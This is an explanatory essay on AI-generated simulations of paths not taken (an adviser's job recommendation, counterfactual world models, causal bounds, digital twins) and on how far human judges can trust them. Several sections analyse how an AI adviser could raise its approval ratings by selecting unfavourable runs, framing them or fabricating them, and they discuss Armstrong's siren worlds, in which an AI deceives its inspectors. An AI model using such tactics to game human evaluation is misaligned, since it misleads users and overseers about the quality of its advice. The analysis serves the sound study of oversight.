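# AI-generated simulations of paths not taken: their value as evidence for human judges and how they can be manipulated

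## Why judges cannot see the paths not taken

A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened in a particular past case if one thing had been different. People make such claims whenever they judge a decision, because a choice is only good or bad compared with the available alternatives. An AI system can now produce a detailed account, in text, numbers, images or video, of how one of those alternatives would have turned out. Such an account is a counterfactual simulation, and the model or program that produces it is a simulator.

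Suppose a woman named Karin has two job offers. Job A is with a large insurer in her city, and job B pays more but is with a small engineering firm three hours away. She asks an AI adviser, which recommends job A, and she takes it. Two years later, she likes the work well enough but has begun to wonder whether job B would have been better. The company that runs the adviser wants her to rate the advice.

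Karin is the judge here, meaning the person whose approval or verdict counts. In other settings the judge is a rater who scores an AI model's answers during training, a regulator, a juror, or a court judge. To rate the advice properly, Karin would have to compare two working lives, and she has had only one.

### Regret as a test of failure

It is natural to think that an AI system has failed people if they would later disapprove of the result. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) relies on a similar idea. It analysed 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude, looking for ones that could leave users with false beliefs, with value judgments that were not their own, or with actions that went against their values. Sharma and colleagues chose these three because each can lead people to do things they might later regret. Among users who treated the chatbot as an authority,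 the most common pattern was to address it as a mentor and ask for direction on careers, relationships and life decisions, which suggests that Karin's question to her adviser is an ordinary one.

Regret was an unreliable sign of harm. In about 50 cases, users sent partners, relatives or exes messages that the chatbot had drafted, and often regretted it immediately. In about 50 others, users adopted conspiracy theories that the chatbot had endorsed and acted on them. Most of these users kept believing the theories, and some lost money or relationships. The evidence is limited to what users wrote within a single conversation, so it cannot show how common either pattern is, but it shows that serious harm can occur without regret.

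The people who sent the messages had two advantages over Karin. They saw that their messages were badly received, and they could easily picture not having sent them. Karin has a tolerable job and no news of the other one, and people don't regret alternatives they never learn about.

As a measure of how good a decision was, regret is how much better the best available alternative would have been than what the person chose. Felt regret is the judge's belief about that quantity. Suppose Karin chose job A, which scores 70 on a 100-point scale of how well things go for her, and job B would have scored 85. Her regret is 15. If she imagines that job B would have scored 65, her felt regret is zero and she gives the adviser a top rating.

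A defender of the original view can reply that "would later disapprove" should mean disapproval by a fully informed Karin. That repairs the definition, but somebody still has to inform her about job B, and until then her approval is only a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what is wanted. Proxies are subject to Goodhart's law, which OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives in its usual wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The paper's example is OpenAI's own training. The company wants helpful and accurate answers, but people can check these only slowly, so it trains a model to predict which answers people will prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) works this way, training an AI model to produce what raters prefer.

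According to *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024), optimizing an imperfect proxy past some critical point typically makes performance on the true objective worse. To notice that point, someone has to be able to measure the true objective, which in Karin's case includes how job B would have gone. There are signs that approval already drifts from what is good for users. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe potential for the harms they studied received more thumbs-up ratings than the baseline, although they acknowledge that some people may have a lasting preference for deferring.

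### Only one of the two outcomes ever happens

The statistician Paul Holland gave Karin's difficulty its standard form. For any two treatments, a unit *u* (a person, a room, a piece of laboratory equipment) has two potential responses, one to each treatment. If *u* is Karin, *Y*<sub>A</sub>(*u*) is how things go for her in job A and *Y*<sub>B</sub>(*u*) is how they go in job B. The effect of taking A rather than B is *Y*<sub>A</sub>(*u*) − *Y*<sub>B</sub>(*u*). Her regret at taking A is *Y*<sub>B</sub>(*u*) − *Y*<sub>A</sub>(*u*), or zero if A was the better job. Nobody can observe both responses on the same unit, so nobody can observe the effect. Holland (1986) called this the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference" in *Statistics and Causal Inference*.

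He emphasised the word *observe*. A school can put a particular fourth grader through a new arithmetic programme or the standard one, and at the end of the year it can observe only one test score. Even someone who flicks a light switch and sees the lamp come on relies on an assumption about how lamps behave when they claim to know that the room would otherwise have stayed dark. Their claim would look much weaker if the light had been going on and off by itself all evening.

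Holland describes two ways round the problem. His "scientific solution" assumes that the person or thing being studied stays the same, so that an earlier or later measurement can stand in for the missing one. Karin could resign and take job B now, but that would answer her question only if it made no difference when she started at the engineering firm and her two years at the insurer did not affect how she fared there. Neither assumption is believable. The "statistical solution" compares groups instead of individuals. If many people like Karin took jobs like A, many others took jobs like B, and nothing else distinguished the two groups, the difference between their averages estimates the average effect. But Karin could still be miserable in job B even if such jobs brought an average gain of five points. Both solutions depend on assumptions that nobody can test, and later work proved that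 even unlimited data can leave a counterfactual question about an individual unanswered.

A question about a path not taken has to be made more specific before anyone can answer it. In *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) describe a procedure common to the main philosophical and statistical accounts of counterfactuals: decide which facts to hold constant, change the one thing at issue, and trace what follows. They criticize how race and gender are used in counterfactuals, but the first step is also difficult for jobs. Would Karin have moved house for job B, or spent six hours a day on trains? Would her relationship have survived? Kasirzadeh and Smart point out that different choices about which imagined worlds count as similar to the real one can lead to contradictory verdicts on the same counterfactual.

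### Forecasts and counterfactuals

While Karin was deciding, the adviser could have forecast how either job would go, and the forecast for the job she took could later have been checked against what happened. A simulator can also predict consequences of that job that the judge has not seen yet, such as where it will have brought Karin in ten years, and the judge can check that prediction by waiting. But an account of job B written two years after she turned it down can never be checked this way, because she never took the job.

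A counterfactual judgment also differs from a forecast because it can draw on what has happened since. In *That was close!*, Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg ran a small experiment on this difference. A player in a grid takes a red or a blue path to a star and wins by arriving within ten steps, while doors on the paths open and close at random. Fifty people judged in advance whether the player would win on a given path. Another fifty watched the whole run, including the door on the path the player had not taken, and judged whether the player would have won that way. Most forecasts fell near the middle of the scale. Most counterfactual judgments were confident, because those viewers had seen when the other door opened.

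Another fifty people then judged whether the player had won or lost *because of* the path taken. Across the 18 trials, their answers correlated closely with the counterfactual judgments (.96) and only weakly with the forecasts (.21). This result is less decisive than it looks, because a rival model that involved no simulation and used only the outcome and the final position of the doors reached .90 with a smaller average error, though it needed seven fitted parameters. Still, forecasts are clearly no substitute for counterfactual judgments. If the engineering firm lost its largest customer six months after Karin turned it down, an honest forecast for job B could have been good even though an honest counterfactual would be bad. The viewers in the experiment could also watch the other door, whereas Karin sees very little of what went on at the engineering firm.

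### How people judge by imagining alternatives

People fill the gap with imagination, and did so long before AI. In *The Simulation Heuristic*, Kahneman and Tversky (1981) proposed that people answer many questions by running something like a model in their heads. To test whether one event caused another, people imagine that the first had not happened and consider whether the second would still occur. They judge how likely an outcome was by how easily they can imagine events leading to it.

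Kahneman and Tversky's best-known example has two travellers, Mr. Crane and Mr. Tees, who share a limousine to the airport and, because of traffic, arrive 30 minutes after both their flights were due to leave. Crane's flight left on time, while Tees's was delayed and left five minutes before they arrived. Of the students who read the story, 96% said that Tees would be more upset. Both men had expected to miss their flights, but Tees can more easily imagine having caught his. Kahneman and Tversky therefore class regret among the "counterfactual emotions", whose strength depends on how easily the better alternative comes to mind.

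That ease depends on rules that have little to do with evidence. In another story, a drugged teenager drives a truck into the car of a Mr. Jones, killing him, and students completed his family's sentence "If only...". When the story had Jones taking an unusual route home, 33 students undid the route. When he took his usual route but left work early, only eight undid the route, and more undid the early departure. People tend to restore what is normal, and no student wrote that Jones would have lived if he had reached the crossing two or three seconds sooner. Viewpoint also mattered. Of the respondents asked to speak for the teenager's relatives, 68% changed something about the teenager, compared with 28% of those who spoke for Jones's relatives. Kahneman and Tversky called these results, which came from student samples, preliminary. They also suspected, without data, that a single plausible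 story makes its ending seem more likely than it is.

The psychologist Tobias Gerstenberg has since turned the idea into the counterfactual simulation model, which makes numerical predictions. *Counterfactual simulation in causal cognition* (Gerstenberg, 2024) describes its three ingredients: a mental model of how the world works, the ability to change one thing in it, and the ability to run the changed version forward. Suppose billiard ball A hits ball B, and B rolls through a gate. To test whether A caused this, the model removes A, keeps everything else the same, and simulates B's path many times. Each run adds small random disturbances to B's motion, because people are not sure exactly where it would have gone. If B misses the gate in three runs out of four, the model gives a 75% probability that A was the cause.

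When one group of people judged whether ball A had caused ball B to go through a gate, and another judged whether B would have missed without A, the two sets of answers correlated at .96 across 18 animations. Stanford HAI's *Modeling How People Make Causal Judgments* (2021) describes two scenes in which the balls move identically and only the path B would have taken without A differs. In one, a brick stands in B's way, and the collision sends B around it and through the gate; viewers say that A caused this. In the other, there is no brick, so B would have gone through anyway, and most people say that A did not cause it. Eye-tracking results also suggest that people imagine the path not taken when they judge causes. About a quarter of their eye movements before the collision landed near the path B would have followed without A, compared with 8% when they only had to judge where B actually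 went.

Anyone who has watched balls roll can run that simulation fairly well. But Karin has never worked at a small engineering firm, so whatever she imagines about job B will come from anecdotes and her mood.

### Letting an AI system supply the missing path

One proposal is therefore to have an AI system imagine the path not taken. Gerstenberg suggests that a generative model could reconstruct a road collision from camera footage, then rerun it with the driver going slower. For Karin, the adviser could use what it knows about her, the engineering firm and the two years since to show her a working life in job B. It would need a world model, a learned model that predicts what follows from a state and an action. Some researchers have proposed training AI models on the ratings people give after seeing simulated outcomes.

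*Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins* (Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested AI simulations of possible futures with 192 Americans aged 18 to 28, who each described a real decision they were facing, a career choice in 26% of cases. Some then talked with an AI-generated version of themselves, 30 years older and with their own cloned voice, who had supposedly taken one of the options. Among people who met only the self from their first option, 18.4% moved towards that option, compared with 8.1% of a control group who thought the decision over unaided. For the second option, the figures were 15.4% and 5.3%. The abstract describes these shifts as significant, but the reported p-values (.068 and .054) are above the usual threshold of .05, and the first comparison is between about seven people and three. The system also generated a third option, which 20% of those who met it chose,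 while 2.7% of the control group moved to any option outside their original two (p = .019). Every older self was designed to describe how its path had turned out well.

The same facts that make the proposal attractive also make it worrying. Karin's approval used to depend on job A and her own vague ideas about job B. Now it depends on what the adviser shows her, and she is judging that adviser's recommendation. If job B looks bad, her rating goes up. This can happen without anyone at the company intending it, as long as training rewards high ratings and gloomy accounts of job B tend to earn them. The adviser can raise its rating without giving better advice in three ways, which call for different remedies.

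Selection means showing only the simulations that favour one verdict. Say the adviser simulates job B 200 times, and Karin ends up better off than in job A in 120 of the runs and worse off in 80. It shows her three of the 80. Each is a faithful output of the simulator, so checking them one by one would reveal nothing wrong. To detect the selection, Karin would need to know how many runs there were and how the rest came out.

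A maker can manipulate a judge through framing even when the simulation is accurate, by choosing the baseline, viewpoint, detail or wording. The adviser could show Karin a fair, typical run of job B but describe the train at ten to six, the rented room and the missed birthdays at length, and give the higher salary half a line. Or it could compare an average month in job B with her best month in job A. The baseline matters because, as Holland pointed out, an effect is always relative to some other treatment. Job A would look splendid next to unemployment. Viewpoint matters too. In the story of Mr. Jones, students undid different facts depending on which family they spoke for, and telling job B from the viewpoint of Karin's partner would probably cause a similar shift.

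Fabrication is presenting a simulation that the maker's own model or evidence does not support. The adviser would be fabricating if it told Karin that the engineering firm would have dismissed her within a year when its own runs put the chance at one in twenty, or when it had made no runs at all. Accuracy is a separate matter, so an honest mistake about job B is not fabrication, but an invented dismissal is, even if the firm really would have let her go. The two can look identical on Karin's screen, and telling them apart would require access to the adviser's runs.

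## Whether a simulator can know what would have happened

Suppose the company behind Karin's adviser gives her every run, describes both jobs in equal detail and invents nothing. Its account of job B could still be wrong, and she and the company might never find out. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves that a world model trained only on what actually happened cannot, by itself, work out what would have happened in a particular case, no matter how large it is or how much data it has. The paper also offers a way round the problem for some physical systems, and uses a boat to illustrate both the problem and the solution.

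### A boat in a hidden current

Suppose a boat sets out on a heading and an unseen current pushes it off course. Before the trip, a world model trained on many such trips can at best predict where the boat will end up on average, over all the currents it might meet. The gap between that prediction and where the boat actually ends up shows how hard the current pushed. But if we use an ordinary world model to estimate where the boat would have ended up on a different heading in that same current, it gives the same average it would have given before the trip, because it doesn't take the outcome into account.

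People can ask three kinds of question about the boat. A *prediction* is about where it will probably end up, given its position and the way its skipper usually steers. An *intervention* is about where it would end up if someone set a particular heading, averaged over the possible currents. An *individual counterfactual* is about where it would have ended up on another heading in the current it actually met. If the adviser tells Karin that 70% of people like her would do well in jobs like B, it has answered an intervention question. She wants the individual counterfactual, because without it she can't tell whether she made a bad decision or had bad luck.

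The standard procedure for answering counterfactual questions, developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, has three steps: abduction, action and prediction. *Counterfactual spaces* (Park, Yang and Icard, 2026) gives the example of a student who skipped a revision class and failed the exam. The question is whether the student would have passed if forced to attend. Abduction infers the hidden circumstances, such as poor preparation or a bad night's sleep, from what happened. Action changes the scenario so that the student attends the class, and prediction works out the exam result with those circumstances unchanged.

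Park and colleagues point out that in Pearl's framework the real and imagined worlds have the same hidden circumstances by definition. This fits the boat, because its heading does not alter the current, but it fits Karin less well. She would have had the same temperament at the engineering firm but a different manager, and nobody can learn what that manager would have been like from her two years at the insurer.

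### Two worlds that produce the same data

A short example shows the idea behind the impossibility proof. Let *U* stand for the hidden circumstances, and let it be equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Suppose that the outcome of action *a* is *Y*(*a*) = *U*, and that there are two possible worlds, one where the alternative action *a*′ has the outcome *Y*(*a*′) = *U* and one where it has the outcome *Y*(*a*′) = 1 − *U*.

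Multiplied by 100, these outcomes could be scores for how well a job goes. Someone who scores 20 in job A would also have scored 20 in job B in the first world, but 80 in the second. If an agency randomly assigned a million people to each job, its records would look the same in both worlds, because every score would turn up equally often in each job. The worlds differ only in which A score goes with which B score, and the agency never sees both scores for the same person.

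Adding another million people or using a larger model would not help, because the records contain no information about how the two worlds differ. Testing the simulator against real outcomes would not help either, because the correct forecasts of those outcomes are the same in both worlds. If a simulator must minimize its worst possible error without information about which world is real, its best answer is 50 for everyone, the same answer it would have given before anyone started work.

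Some generative models turn random numbers, or noise, into outcomes. One could work backwards from Karin's result in job A to the noise that would have produced it, then feed the same noise into the model's version of job B. This looks like Pearl's procedure, but the answer depends on how the noise is labelled. An engineer could relabel the noise for job B, so that 0.2 does what 0.8 did before, without changing how often any outcome occurs. The relabelled model would make the same forecasts and pass the same tests while giving Karin the opposite answer. According to the proof in *Counterfactual World Models*, such relabelling is possible for any continuous noise, and only a system with no hidden randomness avoids the problem entirely.

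A record of accurate forecasts is therefore weak evidence for a simulator's counterfactuals. A company could build both versions, keep the one that makes job B look worse, and publish an honest record of its accurate forecasts. This would not count as fabrication, because the company's model supports what Karin sees.

### How far apart the defensible answers can be

Suppose that 60% of people succeed on path A and 70% on path B, and that people take one or the other effectively at random. What is the chance that someone who took A and failed would have succeeded on B?

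In a group of 100 people, 60 would succeed on path A and 70 on path B. People who would succeed on both paths count toward both totals, so those who would succeed only on B must outnumber those who would succeed only on A by ten. This means at least ten people would succeed only on B. There can be at most forty, because all of them are among the forty who would fail on A. So between 25% and 100% of the people who would fail on A would have succeeded on B.

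Each column of the table describes a population that fits the same success rates.

| Number of people who would succeed | Everyone who succeeds on A also succeeds on B | Failing on A says nothing about B | Nobody fails on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| On both paths | 60 | 42 | 30 |
| Only on A | 0 | 18 | 30 |
| Only on B | 10 | 28 | 40 |
| On neither | 30 | 12 | 0 |
| Chance that B would have worked for someone who failed on A | 25% | 70% | 100% |

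Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, derived the general rule. If *P*<sub>A</sub> and *P*<sub>B</sub> are the success rates, the chance that B would have succeeded where A failed is at least max(0, *P*<sub>B</sub> − *P*<sub>A</sub>) / (1 − *P*<sub>A</sub>) and at most min(*P*<sub>B</sub>, 1 − *P*<sub>A</sub>) / (1 − *P*<sub>A</sub>). Here the bounds are 0.1/0.4 = 0.25 and 0.4/0.4 = 1. They proved that the bounds are sharp, meaning nobody can narrow them without further assumptions or another kind of data.

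The two ends of the range come from making B depend on *U* or on 1 − *U*. Suppose people succeed on A if their *U* is above 0.4 and on B if it is above 0.3. Then a quarter of those who fail on A, the ones with a *U* between 0.3 and 0.4, would have succeeded on B. If B depends on 1 − *U* instead, all of them would have. Anyone who programs a simulator has to choose how the two outcomes are related, perhaps without noticing. In *The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework*, Laudy (2026) uses the same random draw for both options and warns that separate draws would remove any connection between a person's two outcomes. Separate draws would give 70% in this example, so the way a program handles its random numbers can change the answer Karin gets about her own life.

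An adviser could defend any figure in the range. If it had recommended A, it would benefit from saying 25%, because the client would then think B would probably have failed too. A recruiter for B could say 100% based on the same statistics. Two AI systems debating before a judge could each defend one end of the range without misstating any facts.

Justified assumptions can narrow the range. For example, if B never harms anyone who would have succeeded on A, the answer is exactly 25%. That assumption may be reasonable for some medical treatments, but some people who do well at a large insurer would be miserable at a small firm.

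More information about people can also narrow the bounds. *Stratified Analysis of 'Probabilities of Causation'* (Cai, 2012) shows how to do this by dividing the data into groups and combining the results, without any new assumption. Suppose half the population likes large organisations and succeeds 90% of the time on A and 50% on B, while the other half succeeds 30% of the time on A and 90% on B. The overall success rates are still 60% and 70%, but the range for the share of people who failed on A and would have succeeded on B shrinks to 75–100%. For a person in the second group who failed on A, the chance of having succeeded on B is 86–100%. For a person in the first group, the range is 0–100%, so learning more about someone can also show that we can infer less about them from the data than it seemed.

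Combining a randomised experiment with records of what people chose can sometimes settle what would have happened. Tian and Pearl invented a case in which a Mr. A chose to take a drug and died. In the experiment, 16 of every 1,000 people die with the drug and 14 of every 1,000 without it, which makes the drug look nearly harmless. Among 2,000 people who chose for themselves, 2 of the 1,000 users and 28 of the 1,000 non-users died. At the experiment's rate, 28 of these 2,000 people would have died if none had taken the drug. The 28 non-users who died account for all of those deaths, so no user would have died without the drug, and the drug must have killed Mr. A. Tian and Pearl acknowledge that they contrived the numbers. Applying their method to Karin's case would require a randomised experiment on careers like hers, as well as records of what people chose.

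Real choices usually have more than two options and more than two outcomes. Shu and Li (2026), in *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation*, proved that a single formula gives the sharp bounds from experimental and observational data for any number of discrete options and outcomes. An honest adviser with such data could therefore show Karin the whole range of probabilities consistent with it. She would find this less satisfying than a story about her life at the engineering firm, but she could use it to judge how much of any such story came from the data.

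### Letting the outcome stand in for the current

*Counterfactual World Models* proposes starting from where the boat actually finished and adding the change in position that the model predicts from switching headings. Suppose the model predicted that the boat would finish 20 metres east of its start on the heading it took, and predicts 40 metres west on the other heading. Switching headings therefore moves the predicted finish 60 metres west. If the boat actually finished 50 metres east, the corrected estimate for the other heading is 10 metres west of its start. The observed finish already includes the effect of the current, so the model is needed only to estimate the effect of turning the boat.

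This correction works if the boat's engine and the current each add their own push, so that turning the boat changes its position by the same amount whatever the current. In practice, a different heading takes the boat into slightly different water, so the engine and the current do affect each other. But over a short move, they can do this only through the small change in position each has already caused. The researchers proved that, under these conditions, the share of the current's effect that the correction fails to explain shrinks with the square of the move's duration. Halving the duration of a short enough move therefore cuts that share to about a quarter. They also proved that no method using the same information can improve on that rate in general.

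The remedy is consistent with the impossibility proof because it adds an assumption about how the world works. In the example with *U*, both actions have the same average outcome, so the correction always gives *U*. If the truth is 1 − *U*, the correction's average squared error is four times that of a simulator that ignores the outcome.

The researchers tested the correction on simulated systems, where they could rerun an event with the same hidden disturbance and a different action to see the true counterfactual, which they never used in training. On four systems (a robot hand, a ball in a cup, a robot arm and a task of transporting liquid), they measured *R*², the share of the variation in the true counterfactual outcomes that the predictions explained. With the same trained world models, the correction raised *R*² from 38–46% to 86–96%. A predictor with a perfect model of the simulator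 but no information about which disturbance had occurred reached only about 50%. When the researchers swapped in outcomes from other disturbances, *R*² fell to about 6% or lower, so the gain came from information about the particular event. For an underwater vehicle, *R*² reached 90–94% only with sixteen times as much data.

They also tested hindsight planning, in which a planner looks for the action that would have reached a goal in an event that has just occurred. With the correction, the planner found such an action in 35–69% of events, compared with 14–23% for a planner that had the true simulator but had not seen the outcome. Seeing the outcome therefore helped more here than having a perfect simulator. This gives some support to using AI for counterfactual judgments, as long as the assumption holds.

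When it fails, the correction can make predictions worse than ignoring the outcome. In one task a robot pushes a block, and whether it touches the block depends on the command and the disturbance together. For three measures of the block's velocity, the correction gave *R*² values of 6%, −16% and −44%, where negative values are worse than always guessing the average. Ignoring the outcome gave 20–39%. The corrections already used exact average predictions, so a better world model would not have improved them.

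A disturbance that scales the command causes a similar problem. A worn motor that delivers only part of the commanded movement falls further short on larger commands, so no fixed correction suits every command. With a fault of this kind in the robot hand, accuracy fell to 11% or less with the correction, compared with 41–42% without it. In ordinary data, outcomes that vary much more under one action than another suggest that action and disturbance interact. But the absence of this sign does not rule out an interaction, because outcomes vary by exactly the same amount in the *U* and 1 − *U* worlds.

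### From boats to careers

The impossibility result applies to Karin because it does not depend on physics, but the remedy does depend on physics. Suppose the adviser's model predicts an average score of 60 for people like her in job A and 65 in job B, and she scored 70 in A. The correction adds the ten-point difference to the prediction for job B, giving 75. This assumes that whatever raised her score in job A would have helped her just as much in job B, at the engineering firm. If she did well because she likes settled procedures and a large team, the same preference could have lowered her score in job B.

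A dismissal, an illness or a chance meeting can change everything that follows in a career, just as touching or missing the block can change what happens next for the robot. Two years is also much longer than the brief steps to which the researchers applied their correction, one at a time. Tian and Pearl similarly note that a machine's hidden characteristics or a patient's genes stay much the same over time, but new shocks constantly hit people in an economy.

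Even the estimated average difference between the jobs may be wrong. *Counterfactual World Models* gives the example of a skipper who feels the current and steers against it. A model trained on that skipper's trips would confuse the effects of steering with those of the current unless it had the same information about the current. People similarly choose jobs using knowledge of themselves that no dataset contains.

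According to Laudy, a company with suitable data could test whether its simulator gets the results of each option right across groups of similar people. That would be enough to judge whether the adviser's recommendations help its clients on average, but the company still could not test how the two outcomes are related within one person. It could also compare its simulation of Karin in job A with her actual two years there, but a good match would support its account of job B only if the simulator were about as reliable for engineering firms as for insurers. Laudy warns that this assumption can fail without any sign, especially when the option is unlike anything the simulator has learned from.

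The evidence so far suggests that even ordinary forecasts of people's lives are poor. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) used data on American children from birth to age nine to predict 484 outcomes at age fifteen. They had more than 15,000 variables and trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome. Most outcomes were not very predictable, and even for the most predictable ones the models usually did little better than a very simple procedure. In an earlier contest using the same survey, 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes, and the best *R*² was around 0.2 for several of them, according to *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025). Poor forecasts make the counterfactual problem worse, because whatever a model cannot predict from known facts belongs to the hidden circumstances, which link a person's two possible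 outcomes.

These results come from one survey, and adult careers may be easier to predict. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) cautions that the contest did not show that life outcomes are inherently unpredictable, since larger datasets and more informative variables might allow better predictions. *LifeSentence* (2026) offers some evidence for this. It describes a language model that its developers trained further on the life histories of about 65,000 people. The model beat traditional models across 18 tasks, and its developers recommend it for "what-if exploration" of life courses. But even with better forecasts, Karin could not know which of the many possible lives in job B would have been hers.

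A language model could also simulate Karin herself as a digital twin, which is a model given enough information about a real person to answer as that person would. Early results looked impressive. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) cites twins based on interviews and surveys that reproduced people's answers to a social survey 86% as well as the people reproduced their own answers when they took it again. Another set, based on more than 500 answers per person, reached about 88% on a comparable measure but reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects researchers looked for.

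Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave the second set a harder test. They invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as how likely they were to apply for a particular job, and compared each person's answers with those of their twin. Accuracy measured how close the two answers were on the scale, so a twin that answered 6 when the person answered 5 on a 1-to-7 scale scored 0.833. The twins averaged 0.748. Twins given only 14 demographic facts, such as age, education and political party, averaged 0.746. A model with no personal information scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629.

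So hundreds of extra answers about a person added almost nothing to accuracy, though they helped a little in telling people apart. The average correlation between people's answers and their twins' was 0.20, compared with 0.145 when the twins had only demographic facts. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports a similar pattern for personality questionnaires. Models could achieve a low average error while staying close to what is typical of people in general. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, but a limited one. Newer models may do better, but the evidence would have to be that they can distinguish one person from another, since a low average error can come from describing everyone as average.

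Realism is also a poor guide to whether a simulator is reliable. Shanghai AI Laboratory's *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) warns that a video generator can produce strikingly realistic futures and still be unreliable as a simulator if it fails to preserve hidden facts or causes. A film of Karin at her desk in the engineering firm could get the light and furniture right but have no sound basis for showing her as happy or unhappy there.

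Simulated people become more faithful when researchers can correct them. In *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) studied simulated users of AI assistants, which tend to behave like a generic user. They had a model write a description of a real user from a conversation, used the description to simulate the conversation again, and revised the description wherever the simulation departed from the original. After ten rounds, the average fidelity score, assigned by another AI model, rose from 3.41 to 6.10 out of 10. Descriptions from a model trained this way also improved simulations of tasks outside the original conversation, so some of the benefit may carry over to new situations. But each correction needed a record of what the real person had done. The adviser could correct its simulated Karin using her two years in job A, and would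 have no such record for job B.

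## What selection alone can do

Even if the adviser's simulator is excellent and nobody at the company alters any runs, the adviser still decides which runs Karin sees. That alone may be enough to win her approval for bad advice. A thought experiment from 2014 describes the same problem on a much larger scale.

### Worlds that pass inspection

*Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*, a 2014 post on the forum LessWrong by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, describes a hypothetical superintelligent AI that is malicious but tightly constrained. The AI designs possible futures for humanity and shows them to people, with a plan for bringing each one about. If people approve of a future, the plan goes ahead and works perfectly. The AI has to do all of this honestly, so it can do harm only through its choice of which futures to show.

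Such an AI would look for what Armstrong calls a siren world, which people find irresistible when they inspect it but which contains terrible suffering that they fail to find. People's "inspection criteria" include their values, how they would follow up a first impression, the summary figures they would ask for, and any tricks they might use to find out what was really going on. Armstrong expects the AI to succeed because these criteria are far simpler than a whole future, which has plenty of room for suffering where nobody looks.

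If siren worlds are possible, people who searched through every possible world for the one that looked best could find one even without a malicious AI. But because they are selecting for looks, the world they choose is likely to be a marketing world, in which everything serves to impress the inspector. A marketing world may also be bad, but only as a side effect of being optimized to look good, whereas a siren world is optimized to be bad and to hide it.

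To show why a marketing world would probably be bad, Armstrong compares two superintelligences whose worlds an outside observer will score. One world contains happy, independent people whom the superintelligence mostly leaves alone. The other contains puppets that its superintelligence can make do anything and appear to feel anything. Whatever the observer measures, the puppets can score higher, because people who are really happy don't spend all their time showing it.

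Adding more checks changes which world is selected but does not solve the problem. If people screen worlds with a summary score, then an automated check, and then their own inspection, the search will favour worlds that get past all three. Armstrong describes this as a version of Goodhart's law.

### Settling for good enough

Armstrong recommends searching less hard. He thinks siren and marketing worlds are much rarer than good ones but score higher on inspection, so choosing the top-scoring world will probably yield a bad one. Satisficing, which here means picking at random from all the worlds that pass a reasonable standard, will probably yield a good one.

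He gives purely illustrative figures in the discussion below the post, supposing that one world in 10<sup>100</sup> is acceptable and one in 10<sup>120</sup> is a siren or marketing world. A search through 10<sup>102</sup> random worlds would find about a hundred acceptable ones, with a one in 10<sup>18</sup> chance of including a siren or marketing world. A search through 10<sup>121</sup> worlds would find about ten of the dangerous ones, and one of those would rank highest.

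Armstrong also liked a commenter's suggestion to take the first acceptable world. He also suggested considering only the futures that follow from a few real decisions. Twenty-five yes-or-no decisions lead to 2<sup>25</sup> futures (about 33.5 million), which is probably too few to include a marketing world. Limiting the futures this way would not work if one of the decisions were to switch on an AI that was itself trying to do well on inspection.

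A commenter on the post was not convinced that a lower standard would help. The world that scores highest on inspection is probably not the one with the highest true value, but that is no reason to think it is worse than a random world that only just passes. Lowering the standard lets in both better and worse worlds. If the score is people's best estimate of true value, the top-scoring world is still their best choice.

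Armstrong accepted this and said his case rested on the further argument that looking good uses up resources that could have gone into being good. If A is apples and B is bananas, the world with the most bananas probably has no apples.

Whether that rescues his advice depends on how much effort it takes to look good. Imagine two rich worlds with ten units of effort each and two poor worlds with four. One rich world and one poor world put all their effort into making life good, and the other two put it all into looking good. Suppose an inspector gives one point for each unit of real good and two for each unit of appearance. The top world is then the rich one that only looks good, which scores 20 points and contains nothing good. Picking at random from the worlds with at least nine points yields five units of good on average, and picking from all four yields 3.5, so a moderate standard works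 best. If a unit of appearance earned only half a point, the rich world with good lives would come top, and the strictest standard would work best.

Another commenter doubted that good things compete in this way, because wealth, education and equality tend to rise together, and an engineer asked for a fast, efficient car will make it aerodynamic without being told. Armstrong replied that worlds can be high on both measures even though the world that is *highest* on one is low on the other. At every choice between real liberty and a better appearance of liberty, the search would favour the appearance. This argument is most convincing where faking is easy, as it certainly is in a simulation on a screen, where showing Karin miserable at the engineering firm takes the adviser no more effort than showing her happy.

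A proposal by the AI researcher Paul Christiano inspired the post, and he appears to have asked in a comment why the search should be more powerful than the evaluation. Armstrong answered that a powerful search needs only a powerful AI, while an excellent evaluation would require people to have more or less solved the problem of specifying what they value. The adviser has a similar advantage over Karin, because it can simulate a thousand lives in job B in the time she takes to read about one.

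Someone later asked Armstrong whether he would now rather carefully model what people are unsure about than use a weaker search. He largely agreed, but thought some pressure against optimizing might still be useful.

Satisficing has a more basic weakness when the maker of the simulations wants a particular verdict. It is safe only if people pick at random from the acceptable worlds. In the scenario with the malicious AI, people who took the first acceptable world they saw would get a siren world, because the AI would show them one first. Karin's adviser also controls what she sees.

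### The worst of ten honest runs

The adviser needs far less than a siren world. One accurate but untypical run in which job B goes badly will do.

A small model shows how much the adviser can gain. Suppose the simulated outcomes of job B follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and job A is worth −0.5. On the 100-point scale for how well things go for Karin, this could mean job B averages 75 with a standard deviation of 10, while job A gave her 70. Job B would have been five points better on average, so some regret is warranted.

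Even an honest adviser who shows Karin a single unselected run will mislead her about 31% of the time, because job B looks worse than job A whenever the run comes out below −0.5. The probability of that is Φ(−0.5), where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point.

Suppose the adviser makes *n* independent runs and shows her only the worst. Job B looks better only if every run comes out above −0.5, so the chance that it looks worse is 1 − (1 − 0.31)<sup>*n*</sup>. With ten runs, that chance is 97.5%.

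| Runs made | Chance that the worst run makes job B look worse than job A | Average score of the worst run |
|---|---|---|
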